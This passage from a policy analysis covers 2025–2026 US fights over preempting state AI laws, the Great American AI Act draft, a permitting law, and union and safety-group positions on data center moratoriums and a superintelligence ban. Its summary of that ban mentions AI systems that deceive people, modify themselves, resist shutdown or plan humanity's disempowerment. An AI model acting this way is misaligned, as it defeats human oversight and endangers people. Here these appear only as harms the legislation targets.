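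Unions and safety groups can't take much credit for the 99–1 margin. The Economic Policy Institute's list of opponents also includes civil rights groups, state attorneys general and members of Congress from across the political spectrum. Senators also have little reason to go on record for a provision once it is certain to lose, so the argument before the vote may have been much closer.

### The defense bill and the executive order

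In November 2025, supporters of preemption tried again through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members on November 20 that it was "outrageous" for Big Tech to be back only months after the Senate's vote. Negotiators left preemption out of the text they released on December 7.

That month, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Unions and their allies wrote in the April 2026 letter to Congress, which the Economic Policy Institute first published as *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*, that the order "purports to block states from protecting their own residents." A president can't repeal a state's statutes, and the order didn't stop states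 from passing new ones. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, and Illinois and California passed more AI laws in 2026.

In a March 2026 framework, the White House then asked Congress to overturn state AI regulations, which the order could not do. The framework also called for a federal ban on unauthorized digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses. SAG-AFTRA has spent years campaigning for that protection, so a side deal with the union was possible. Labor scholars told Bloomberg Government that the likeness provisions could strengthen entertainment unions in their negotiations. SAG-AFTRA declined to comment because it was in contract talks.

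### Joint letters and separate campaigns

Two groups that oppose the same bill in the same week may be working together or acting independently. The letters they sign are the best public evidence of whether they coordinated, though groups can also coordinate in private.

| Date | Action | Unions | Safety groups | Joint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Letter against the moratorium | AFL-CIO and 29 labor organizations | None | No |
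| November 2025 | Letter against preemption in the defense bill | AFL-CIO | None | No |
| April 2026 | Letter for a federal minimum that states can exceed | AFL-CIO, AFT, AFSCME, CWA, SEIU, UFCW and others | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes |
| June 4, 2026 | Statements against the Great American AI Act | AFL-CIO, AFT, flight attendants | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Alliance for Secure AI | No |
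| June 18, 2026 | Letter against the Great American AI Act | AFT, AFSCME, CWA, SEIU, Writers Guild of America West | Alliance for Secure AI | Yes |

The joint letters came only in 2026. In the 2025 letters, the AFL-CIO spoke only for labor, and safety groups may well have run their campaigns that year without any contact with labor.

The two joint letters also treat catastrophic risk differently. The April letter is about workers and never mentions it. The June letter, published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), lists an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon among its leading examples, next to sexual abuse material and racist loan decisions. Five large unions endorsed a safety argument by signing it.

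It is less clear how much they gave up by doing that. More than 130 groups and individuals signed the letter, including parents' organizations, arts councils and state legislators, and it addressed a concern of nearly every signer.

### The Great American AI Act

#### What the draft offered

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft with four colleagues. They had not yet formally introduced it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single national framework and said only a policy written by both parties would last.

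The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes a much narrower ban than the moratorium. For three years, states could not have laws that specifically target the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI, and people could still sue under ordinary law. Trahan's office said the ban would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It would also "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the draft does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

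In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had national duties, several of them stricter than California's:

| Subject | State frontier laws | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Required in Illinois, dropped from California's SB 53 | Required nationwide, by federally licensed auditors |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million in California | Up to $1 million a day |
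| Whistleblowers | California protects employees but not contractors | Employees and contractors, with double back pay |
| Incident reports | 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The auditors would have judged whether a developer's precautions achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," a standard SB 53 does not set. But the summary lists no power to keep a model off the market if it fails. It also describes auditors as immune from claims over losses caused by models they have audited, which may make them less careful.

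Unions would have kept their workplace laws and gained a new disclosure rule for layoffs involving AI. Employers already have to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. If AI was a substantial factor, the draft would have required the notice to describe the AI, estimate what share of the job losses it caused and report any retraining. For displaced workers, the draft offered only a study of how an assistance program might work.

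#### Why it could have split them

The draft contained much of what business opponents had made safety groups give up in California. Encode's objection to preemption leaves room for a strong federal standard, and nationwide audits with large fines are at least a start toward one. A safety group could have accepted the draft and reasonably told unions that SB 947-style rules were safe.

Unions could have dropped out even more easily, by accepting the layoff notices, keeping their deployment rules and leaving frontier models to safety groups. The ban did threaten labor's demand for consent and payment before AI training, because a state law requiring them would regulate development. That demand matters a great deal to writers and voice actors but not much to warehouse workers.

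#### How they responded

Randi Weingarten of the AFT and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union both rejected the draft with a "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. They called it a giveaway to the AI industry and said it would give "free rein to a handful of billionaires." They didn't mention audits, layoff notices, or the fact that deployment rules would survive. Their statement, which they said echoed the AFL-CIO's, is mostly about who can be trusted. Distrust of AI companies was also one of the better explanations for SAG-AFTRA's support of SB 1047.

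On the safety side, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from addressing new harms as the technology changes. Earlier that week, his group had begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The group was campaigning against preemption before the draft was public, so better audit provisions probably would not have won its support.

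Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was more open to a deal. He praised the draft for dealing with catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." He thought the draft fell short of that, citing child safety and consumer protection as areas where states had done far more.

Encode and the Future of Life Institute did not sign the June letter, and their positions on the draft are unclear. Not signing does not imply support, since the AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation did not sign either and had already publicly opposed the draft.

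#### Can a law separate development from deployment?

The signatories of the June letter explained why a ban on development rules should worry people who care about deployment. If a state forbids AI systems to explain how to build a bioweapon, a company complies mainly by training its model to refuse, so its lawyers can argue that the rule regulates development. The signatories cited AB 1064, a California bill to keep chatbots that endanger children off the market. The bill was written as a deployment rule, but critics had said that complying with it would force companies to change how they train and test their models.

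They worried more about lawsuits than about the text. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case the state would have won rather than spend years arguing over whether federal law preempts a state law.

This argument is strong for rules about what a model may produce but much weaker for most of the laws unions have won. An employer can provide the human review that SB 947 requires without anyone retraining a model. The signatories counted AB 1836, one of SAG-AFTRA's replica bills, among the laws at stake, but it is mainly about what people do with replicas, so a court could well have left it alone. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that states would also have kept their authority over labor protections.

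Unions therefore opposed a ban that would have done little direct damage to their workplace laws. They may have feared the lawsuits, or expected Congress to widen the ban after passing a narrow one. They may also have been returning a favor to allies who signed their letter in April, though nobody has said so.

#### Why safety groups might refuse a better law

A safety group had reason to turn down a bill stricter than California's law, because preemption would have blocked future state laws as well as current ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's state frontier laws are worth 3 units to the group and that it expects the states to add laws worth 2 more within three years. A federal law worth 4 units is better than the current state laws, but accepting it means giving up an expected 5.

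A group that expected nothing more from the states would accept the federal offer, worth 4. A safety group's loyalty to the coalition therefore depends partly on how well frontier bills are doing in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026 they were doing fairly well. If governors started vetoing them again, the federal offer would look better.

Another, simpler reason to discount the refusals is that the draft was already in trouble. A House Democratic commission rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups opposed it too. Refusing an offer that probably won't become law means giving up little, so a draft with the votes to pass would have tested the coalition much harder.

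### The permitting law of 2026

The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) 62–33 on November 19, 2026, the House followed 249–176 on December 1, and President Trump signed it on December 3. The law speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, power plants and data centers. Some critics also called it preemption, but it does not appear to override any state law on AI models or AI at work.

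BAAJA mainly targets the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. BAAJA shortens those studies and the time for challenging an approval in court. It affects projects that need a federal permit or use federal land or money, and courts can no longer halt them for violating NEPA, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026).

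The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of tech companies, said in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) that the bill "preempts the few levers" local, state and tribal authorities have over those companies. The clearest example is NEPA, a federal law. A town or tribe that loses it has less influence over a data center but keeps its own ordinances. Parts of BAAJA may reach further, since a summary of Industrial Info Resources' *With Passage of U.S. Permitting Reform, Proposed Projects Could Move Forward* says the bill "Limits State Roadblocks."

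People disagree about whether BAAJA is a data center bill. Within hours of its release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers in their messaging, according to a leaked transcript cited in Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Some supporters answered that it wouldn't help data centers, which Heatmap News also considers false. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, called it "very much a data center bill" because electricity is the biggest obstacle to building AI infrastructure. The bill is also meant to make data center developers pay for their own power.

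#### Unions on both sides

The unions that had stood together against preemption split over BAAJA. *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform* (McIntosh, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO, North America's Building Trades Unions, the Teamsters, the Laborers, the Iron Workers and the electricians' union, IBEW, among BAAJA's supporters. IBEW took longer to decide than much of the construction sector, which already supported the bill when Heatmap News published *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026) in early October.

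Their reason was jobs for their members. The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026) gave members a script for telling their representatives that delays "stall the projects that put Boilermakers to work."

The National Education Association, the dockworkers' union ILWU, several public-employee unions, and unions representing flight attendants and nurses opposed the bill, according to *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), a post on the climate blog Hill Heat. Johnson wrote that the bill threatened tens of thousands of federal employees' jobs, so some of these unions were also protecting their members' jobs.

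In a letter to House members, the ILWU (2026) accepted that permits should be efficient but objected to data centers on public land. Three senators had proposed keeping them off national forests and land managed by the Interior Department, but the bill had no such limit. Sara Nelson, who had said "Hard no" to the Great American AI Act in June, later wrote that the AI lobby was among BAAJA's biggest supporters. Her union belongs to the AFL-CIO, which took the opposite position on the bill.

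In April, union leaders criticized the White House framework for speeding up data center permits and overriding state AI laws. By November, the AFL-CIO was backing BAAJA, a bill that would also speed up those permits. The bill was more attractive to unions than the framework because it also covered wind, solar and transmission projects and was written with Democrats. It also promised immediate work for influential unions in the federation.

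A union can, without contradiction, want a data center built and want rules for the company that trains models in it. The Iron Workers' California council supported SB 1047 and SB 53, and the national union supported BAAJA. A safety group can work with the Iron Workers on audits but would be unwise to count on them for a campaign to slow construction.

The main safety groups' positions on BAAJA are unclear. The law barely addresses their usual concerns, and it affects catastrophic risk mostly by giving developers more electricity, and so more computing power, sooner. Groups that want to slow frontier development have a reason to oppose it, but those that mainly want disclosure and audits have much less reason to, and might not want to anger the building trades over it.

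### From blocking bills to writing one

Preemption fails if Congress does nothing, so unions and safety groups only had to prefer the existing state laws to each proposal, and their reasons could be entirely different. To pass a federal law, they would have to agree on which developers to audit, what employers must tell workers and who pays when AI does harm, and then win enough votes in Congress.

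In the joint June letter, signatories asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it," but didn't propose what the floor should include. The joint April letter is more specific, but only about the parts of the floor that concern workers.

Still, the partners agree on a federal floor, which is useful for a coalition with different priorities. In the earlier bargaining example, they had only one bill to divide. With a floor, a partner that does badly in the federal bill can still seek the rest from the states, so the partners have less to disagree about.

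Overriding state laws is what the AI industry most wants from Congress. Lawmakers may be unable to pass strong federal rules without offering some preemption in return, and the coalition would then have to decide what protections it would accept in exchange. The signatories of the June letter wanted "far stronger protections" than the state laws in every area that Congress would take over. Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter, set a condition of his own that would be easier to meet. He asked for a standard that protects at least as much as it preempts.

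Congress could exploit the difference by writing a frontier AI law that is strong enough to satisfy Steinhauser but also overrides state rules on AI at work, including SB 947. Safety groups would then have to turn down rules they had wanted for years in order to save laws that unions had won.

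## Pause and moratorium proposals, and the split among unions

While unions and safety advocates were fighting preemption in 2026, lawmakers proposed other AI policies. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed help for workers displaced by AI.

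All three bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. But they differ widely in how much they focus on catastrophic risk and how much on jobs, so their supporters provide some evidence of which unions a safety group could work with.

### The data center moratorium

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers as soon as it became law. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling.

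Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws that expressly ended the moratorium and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews AI products before their release and approves only those that are safe, effective and no threat to working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth
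- new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and need the approval of the communities around them
- new data centers create union jobs, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements (contracts that set the terms of employment for a whole construction project)

Because Congress would have to meet all of these conditions, no coalition partner could restart construction by making a side deal. A law on layoffs, for example, would satisfy many unions but leave the safety and energy conditions unmet. This protection is limited, though, because a congressional majority that wanted more data centers could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

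The conditions are also vague. Shakeel Hashim complained in Transformer that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective." The jobs condition sets no acceptable level of displacement, even though no law could ensure that AI displaces nobody.

The moratorium would reduce catastrophic risk mainly by slowing the growth of computing power. Companies could still train models in the data centers they already have, and could try to build new ones abroad. To discourage building abroad, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. Hashim called the export ban a stopgap at best, and noted that the bill has no plan for an international treaty.

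#### Jobs and extinction in the bill

The bill opens with ten examples of warnings about AI, and six of them concern lost jobs. One of those six is a report that Amazon plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. Only one of the ten, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out," gives odds of extinction. A second list, of calls for regulation or a pause, is mostly about safety.

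Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, and her office described the safety condition differently. In the March announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), the condition included threats to "the future of humanity." *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability."

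The publicity fits Hashim's view that safety is a junior partner in the coalition against AI, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) kept the phrase "the future of humanity" and the requirement for federal approval.

#### Who supported it

According to Arria, the unions that back the bill include National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants. None of these three represents people who build data centers.

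Axios reported that the presidents of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) appeared with Sanders in April as he sought support for a moratorium. This did not commit their unions to the bill, as Randi Weingarten of the AFT later made clear.

It is unclear whether any major safety group endorsed the moratorium. At a protest in San Francisco a few days before the bill was announced, activists who feared extinction were excited to "have Bernie on our side," according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. But relations with the established groups were poor. Transformer reported that Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir had accused safety advocates of "coziness around AI development."

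The labor writer Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments about existential risk were alienating some people on the labor left. Some of them think AI companies exaggerate how fast the technology is improving, and that talk of superintelligence helps the companies do this. A union can therefore support the moratorium while rejecting a safety group's reasons for it.

### The superintelligence ban

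The second Sanders bill is much closer to what safety advocates have asked for. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development. The pause would end once a new federal department was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans to the department before building advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design nuclear, chemical, or biological weapons, deceiving people, or modifying their own functions.

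The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of any it found, such as the ability to resist a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty." The United States would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

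#### What counts as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar set a lower threshold for "superintelligence" than the term usually implies, which is AI far beyond human ability. Their definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

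The first part of the definition would also ban artificial general intelligence. The bill's scope would depend largely on how the department interpreted "a broad range," because a strict reading could cover models that companies already sell. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped AI would bring medical breakthroughs.

The definition also matters to unions. The sponsors' summary contains no job-protection provision, but a permanent ban on systems that match people at most kinds of mental work would still protect office workers, because those systems are the most likely to replace them across the economy. The ban would do much less for drivers or call center staff, whom employers can replace with narrower systems.

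Sanders and Casar have put most of their ideas about jobs into other bills. Casar's office says he has a separate bill on AI-related job loss that would tax AI. In June, Sanders proposed a public wealth fund funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Separate bills avoid a fight over what to include, but they make it easier for Congress to pass one and ignore the others.

#### Who supported it

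Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Another, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, has started a petition for the bill.

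Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had been open to a deal on preemption in June, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but said in a statement that "a more measured approach is necessary." Safety groups, like unions, differ about how much to demand.

Unions' positions on the bill are unclear. Several labor groups had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but its ban on superintelligence is conditional, while the bill's is permanent. A union could therefore sign the declaration in good faith and still refuse to support the bill.

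### The Make AI Work for Americans Act

Sen. Mark Kelly's bill would raise money from technology companies for workers through a "Big Tech tax" paid into an AI Horizon Fund. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a list of endorsements from Kelly's office, gives a fairly good idea of the bill's contents. The bill would support job training, apprenticeships and paid work that leads to a credential, and would increase unemployment benefits. It would also create many more national service jobs, partly for young people who can't find entry-level work.

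None of the endorsers mentions halting construction or development, or requiring developers to reduce catastrophic risk. Kelly's supporters mostly assume that companies will keep building and selling AI. Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic official, praised the bill's ideas for pushing AI adoption "in a pro-worker direction."

Weingarten endorsed the bill, as did Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, and the leaders of a Teamsters local and a grocery workers' local. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, also supported it. People who have profited from the technology industry can more easily accept a tax on it than a ban on its most ambitious products.

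| | Data center moratorium | Superintelligence ban | Make AI Work for Americans Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | No new or upgraded AI data centers | Permanent ban on superintelligence, temporary pause on advanced AI | None mentioned by its endorsers |
| What ends it | Laws on safety, jobs and energy that expressly lift the halt | For the pause, a new department's rules and review process | Not applicable |
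| Catastrophic-risk provisions | Federal approval before release, as a condition for lifting the halt | Monitoring, approval before release, banned abilities, prison terms | None mentioned |
| Job-protection provisions | Policies against displacement and union construction jobs, as conditions | None in the sponsors' summary | Training, paid work, higher unemployment benefits |
| Union support | Nurses, professors, flight attendants | Unclear | Presidents of the AFT and the Teamsters, two locals |
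| Safety groups | Unclear | Alliance for Secure AI stopped short of endorsing | Unclear |

Kelly's bill resembles the side deals that could break up a coalition, because it would give unions money for displaced workers and leave frontier developers alone. Sterri and Skjelbred feared that such help would make workers lose interest in a ban on frontier research. Weingarten endorsed Kelly's bill in September and still called for a pause on frontier AI in December, which doesn't fit that fear. But the bill hadn't passed, so she had not yet received anything that might satisfy her.

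### Randi Weingarten's call for a pause

#### What she asked for

On December 1, 2026, Weingarten called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. She wants the pause to last until "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified safeguards are in place." She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities, eventually perhaps faster than people can oversee.

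These demands concern the development of AI, which unions have mostly left alone. They are close to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI until the government has rules and would ban systems that can modify themselves. Weingarten's version is much less detailed. She sets no threshold for which systems pose a potentially catastrophic risk, and she doesn't say who would decide or what would count as an adequate safeguard, so a developer could claim that its precautions already met her standard.

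#### Her reasons

Weingarten mainly argues that companies are developing AI faster than anyone can learn to understand or control it. She stresses that some of the people warning about the danger are building the systems. In her view, commercial competition rewards speed, and no company should decide alone how much risk everyone else has to accept. She wants governments to set enforceable standards because companies' voluntary promises are not enough.

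She also worries about AI's financial risks. In September the AFT asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the debt behind the AI boom. The AFT (2026) called the danger an "existential threat" to the retirement security of its 1.875 million members, so "existential" does not always refer to extinction, even in the AFT's own warnings about AI.

The financial argument can also count against a pause. If investors have bet too much on AI, a sudden halt to frontier development could cause the fall in share prices that Weingarten fears and shrink members' retirement savings. She could answer that the fall would be worse if it came later. But a union that wanted only to protect pensions would probably ask for tighter financial rules before asking for a pause, so her call for one suggests that she takes the other dangers seriously.

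#### Whether she speaks for the union

Weingarten seems to have called for a pause on her own authority as president. She writes "I am calling" for one, but uses "we" and "our union" for things the AFT has done, such as sending the letter to Bessent. The AFT (2026) updated its toolkit in May, but the resolution on AI in it dates from 2024. The toolkit describes the resolution as a statement on the benefits and risks of AI, educators' oversight of AI and the terms for collective bargaining. A pause on frontier development would go well beyond that.

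The call still matters, because a union president has considerable influence over the union's lobbying, and the headline of her post uses her title. But it doesn't show that 1.875 million teachers, nurses and public employees support a pause. A safety group seeking more than her personal support could ask the AFT to adopt a resolution or assign its lobbyists to a particular bill.

#### The training academy

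The AFT runs the National Academy for AI Instruction with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of which develop the kind of frontier models that Weingarten wants to pause. She calls the academy "independent" and "educator-led," and says it helps teachers find out what AI is good for and set conditions for its use. She wrote that her call for a pause was not a call to walk away from companies that accept binding safeguards.

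The union has also negotiated directly with one of the funders. In September 2026 the AFT (2026), its New York City affiliate and Microsoft announced a National AI Safety & Privacy Standard for schools, which they said would be legally enforceable. Weingarten writes in her post that companies that want a place in classrooms must make binding commitments on student data, safety and accountability, certified by an independent party. "Safety" here mainly means protecting children and their data, but she uses the standard as a model for frontier AI, where she also wants binding, independently verified commitments.

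The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objected that the union had a conflict of interest because it signed its standard with Microsoft, which funds the union's academy. The objection has some merit, because the AFT would find it harder to enforce the standard strictly against a partner whose money it needed.

The money does not seem to have bought Weingarten's silence, though. The companies' $23 million over five years comes to about $2.50 a year for each AFT member. That may be enough to make the union's staff more polite to its donors, but few teachers' livelihoods depend on it. A skeptic could object that a call for a pause does the donors no harm until it becomes a bill. If the AFT lobbied for such a bill and the donors kept giving, both sides' independence would be easier to believe.

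#### Her refusal to back a data center moratorium

Mills Rodrigo reported that Weingarten had appeared at an event where Sanders unveiled his bill for a national moratorium on data center construction, but said over the summer that the AFT did not support one.

She can consistently oppose a moratorium and support a pause. The moratorium would stop a data center meant for hospital records as well as one meant for training a dangerous model, while the pause would apply only to the model. Rejecting the moratorium also spared the AFT a fight with the construction unions, which belong to the same federation, though it isn't known whether this influenced her.

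An effective pause would still affect those unions. Companies build some data centers to train new models and others to run existing ones, and a pause on frontier development would reduce the need for training centers. Demand for data centers that run existing models could keep growing, so electricians would probably lose less work under a pause than under a moratorium. It is hard to say how much less, because the same data center can often do both.

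### What construction unions would lose

Construction work can pay well by the hour, but workers may wait months between projects. Data centers have become important to building workers because other projects have become scarce. Without data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June 2026 would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo. Data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July. At that pace, a yearlong moratorium would delay about $78 billion of work, though much of this money pays for materials and equipment.

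The moratorium bill would also stop projects already under way. Construction could not "commence or proceed," so workers would have to leave half-finished sites on the day the bill took effect, and it would not compensate them. The bill promises union jobs with good wages in the data centers that companies build afterward, but nobody could say when that would be, or whether communities would approve enough projects to replace the lost work.

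#### Agreements with OpenAI

North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, already gets some of those union jobs without the bill. In March 2026, the month Sanders announced his moratorium, the coalition announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for building Oracle and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Michigan.

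In terms of the earlier bargaining example, these agreements improve the building trades' outside option. Sanders could offer to make union labor a condition of lifting the moratorium, but OpenAI offered work that could start right away. To win the building trades over, the moratorium's supporters would have to offer something better than the work the unions already had.

#### Lobbying against moratoriums

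The companies gain political support from these arrangements. By March, more than 100 communities had halted data centers and 12 states were considering statewide moratoriums, according to Sanders's office. Mills Rodrigo found that construction unions were at the forefront of opposition to such measures, both in the states and in Washington. He described the relationship as mutually beneficial, with tech companies giving contracts to union labor and the unions resisting policies that would slow construction.

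Construction unions would oppose a ban on their work even if OpenAI had never signed an agreement, and a company may hire union labor because it needs thousands of trained electricians. But a local apprentice is a more sympathetic witness at a public hearing than an AI executive, so a union's truthful testimony about local jobs can also help the company get its building.

### An argument between two unions

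The disagreement became public in August 2026, when Don Slaiman wrote an opinion article for *The New York Times*. Slaiman is the political coordinator of Local 26 of the electricians' union, whose members build data centers in Northern Virginia. According to Mills Rodrigo, Slaiman argued that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centers.

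Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, answered in *The Guardian* in September that labor must unite against data center construction because of the technology the centers make possible. The union's members do the kind of office work that AI companies hope to automate.

Slaiman is right that many ordinary services need data centers, and the Senate bill would cover some that don't run AI. A large site with liquid cooling would count as an AI data center even if it only stored films. But the moratorium would leave existing sites open, so it would not immediately cut off services such as online banking. His argument is stronger against a long moratorium, during which demand for these services would grow and old equipment would need upgrading.

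Turner is right that a data center can employ an electrician for two years and then run software that replaces clerks for much longer. The moratorium he proposes is less certain to help the clerks, because employers can already buy AI that runs in existing data centers. It might make that AI more expensive or slow its improvement, but Turner's union would still need a contract or a deployment rule to protect a particular clerk's job.

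Slaiman and Turner mostly disagreed about whose members' work should come first. Environmental groups had a similar argument with the Laborers over the Keystone XL pipeline, but in this case both sides were unions. Slaiman's members would lose work under a moratorium, and Turner's members fear losing work without one, so neither union could concede just to avoid a conflict.

### The AFL-CIO's resolution

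The AFL-CIO has members on both sides. At its national convention in Minneapolis in June 2026, delegates easily passed a resolution telling elected leaders to choose between Big Tech's profits and working people, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. The resolution asked leaders to support "responsible and careful technological change."

An electrician and a nurse could both vote for that, because the electrician could take "responsible" to mean building a data center with union labor and the nurse could take it to mean not building it yet. Speakers at the convention attacked surveillance pricing, monitoring software and digital replicas, none of which divides office workers from construction workers. Jamie Brown of National Nurses United, which supports the moratorium, told delegates that billionaires wanted to use AI to "de-skill" and replace workers.

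The federation's leaders were more definite about data centers in interviews. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, told Axios that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities need them. She and others made clear they did not support the moratorium. Mills Rodrigo also cited the federation's Resolution 7, "We want good jobs today and tomorrow," as an example of its reluctance to side with the many Americans who oppose data centers near their homes.

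The AFL-CIO published a detailed list of AI policy demands in October 2025, so Merchant was a little unfair to think that its head would have no clear answer if asked what she wanted. But the list left out frontier models and data center construction, the two subjects on which a pause or moratorium would have forced the federation to take sides. Keeping the language broad allowed its unions to keep campaigning together for workplace laws.

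The federation could pass a resolution that suited both camps, but when Congress took up the permitting law in November, the federation had to choose between them and sided with the construction unions.

### Choosing allies one union at a time

No single union or federation speaks for labor on an AI pause, so a safety group seeking allies has to know what each union's members would gain or lose and pick its partners accordingly.

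Unions' willingness to stop data centers does not necessarily match their interest in catastrophic risk. National Nurses United supports the moratorium, but Brown's speech was about deskilling and replacement. Weingarten talks about existential risk much as safety advocates do, yet she refused to support the moratorium. A group seeking union allies would therefore approach the nurses first about limiting computing power and Weingarten first about pausing dangerous models.

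A safety group's choice of policy also determines how much opposition it creates. If it endorsed the moratorium, it would be asking construction workers to give up wages now for a benefit that everyone shares. The building trades would have less reason to fight audits or a narrowly defined pause. A group that thinks only a halt to new computing power would work may have to accept the trades' opposition or support public money for the workers the halt would put out of work.

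AI companies can choose among unions too, and they have more to offer. OpenAI has partnerships with both the building trades and the teachers' union. Construction unions lobby against moratoriums that would hurt the company as well as their own members, while Weingarten, the teachers' union president, has called for a pause on the company's most dangerous work. The difference probably has less to do with principles than with how members earn their living, because teachers would still have jobs if frontier development stopped.

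Kelly's tax-funded bill suggests another way for companies to win labor support. If unions mainly want money for displaced workers, AI companies could agree to a tax in exchange for fewer restrictions on development. O'Brien has endorsed the bill, and the Teamsters' main demands on AI concern drivers, so he could accept such a bargain without abandoning any of his public demands.

Safety groups would find it hard to match these offers. They can help a union with research, publicity and lobbying, and support its workplace bills. But they don't employ electricians, so they can't promise an apprentice in Northern Virginia another two years of work.

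## What lobbying and campaign data show about mixed coalitions

Safety groups can't offer unions work, as AI companies can, but they can add a different kind of supporter to a union's bill. Political scientists have used records of lobbying on thousands of bills and regulations to test whether mixed coalitions do better than coalitions of similar groups. None of the studies covered AI bills, so they give only a rough idea of what unions and AI safety advocates gain by backing the same law.

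### Which bills committees take up

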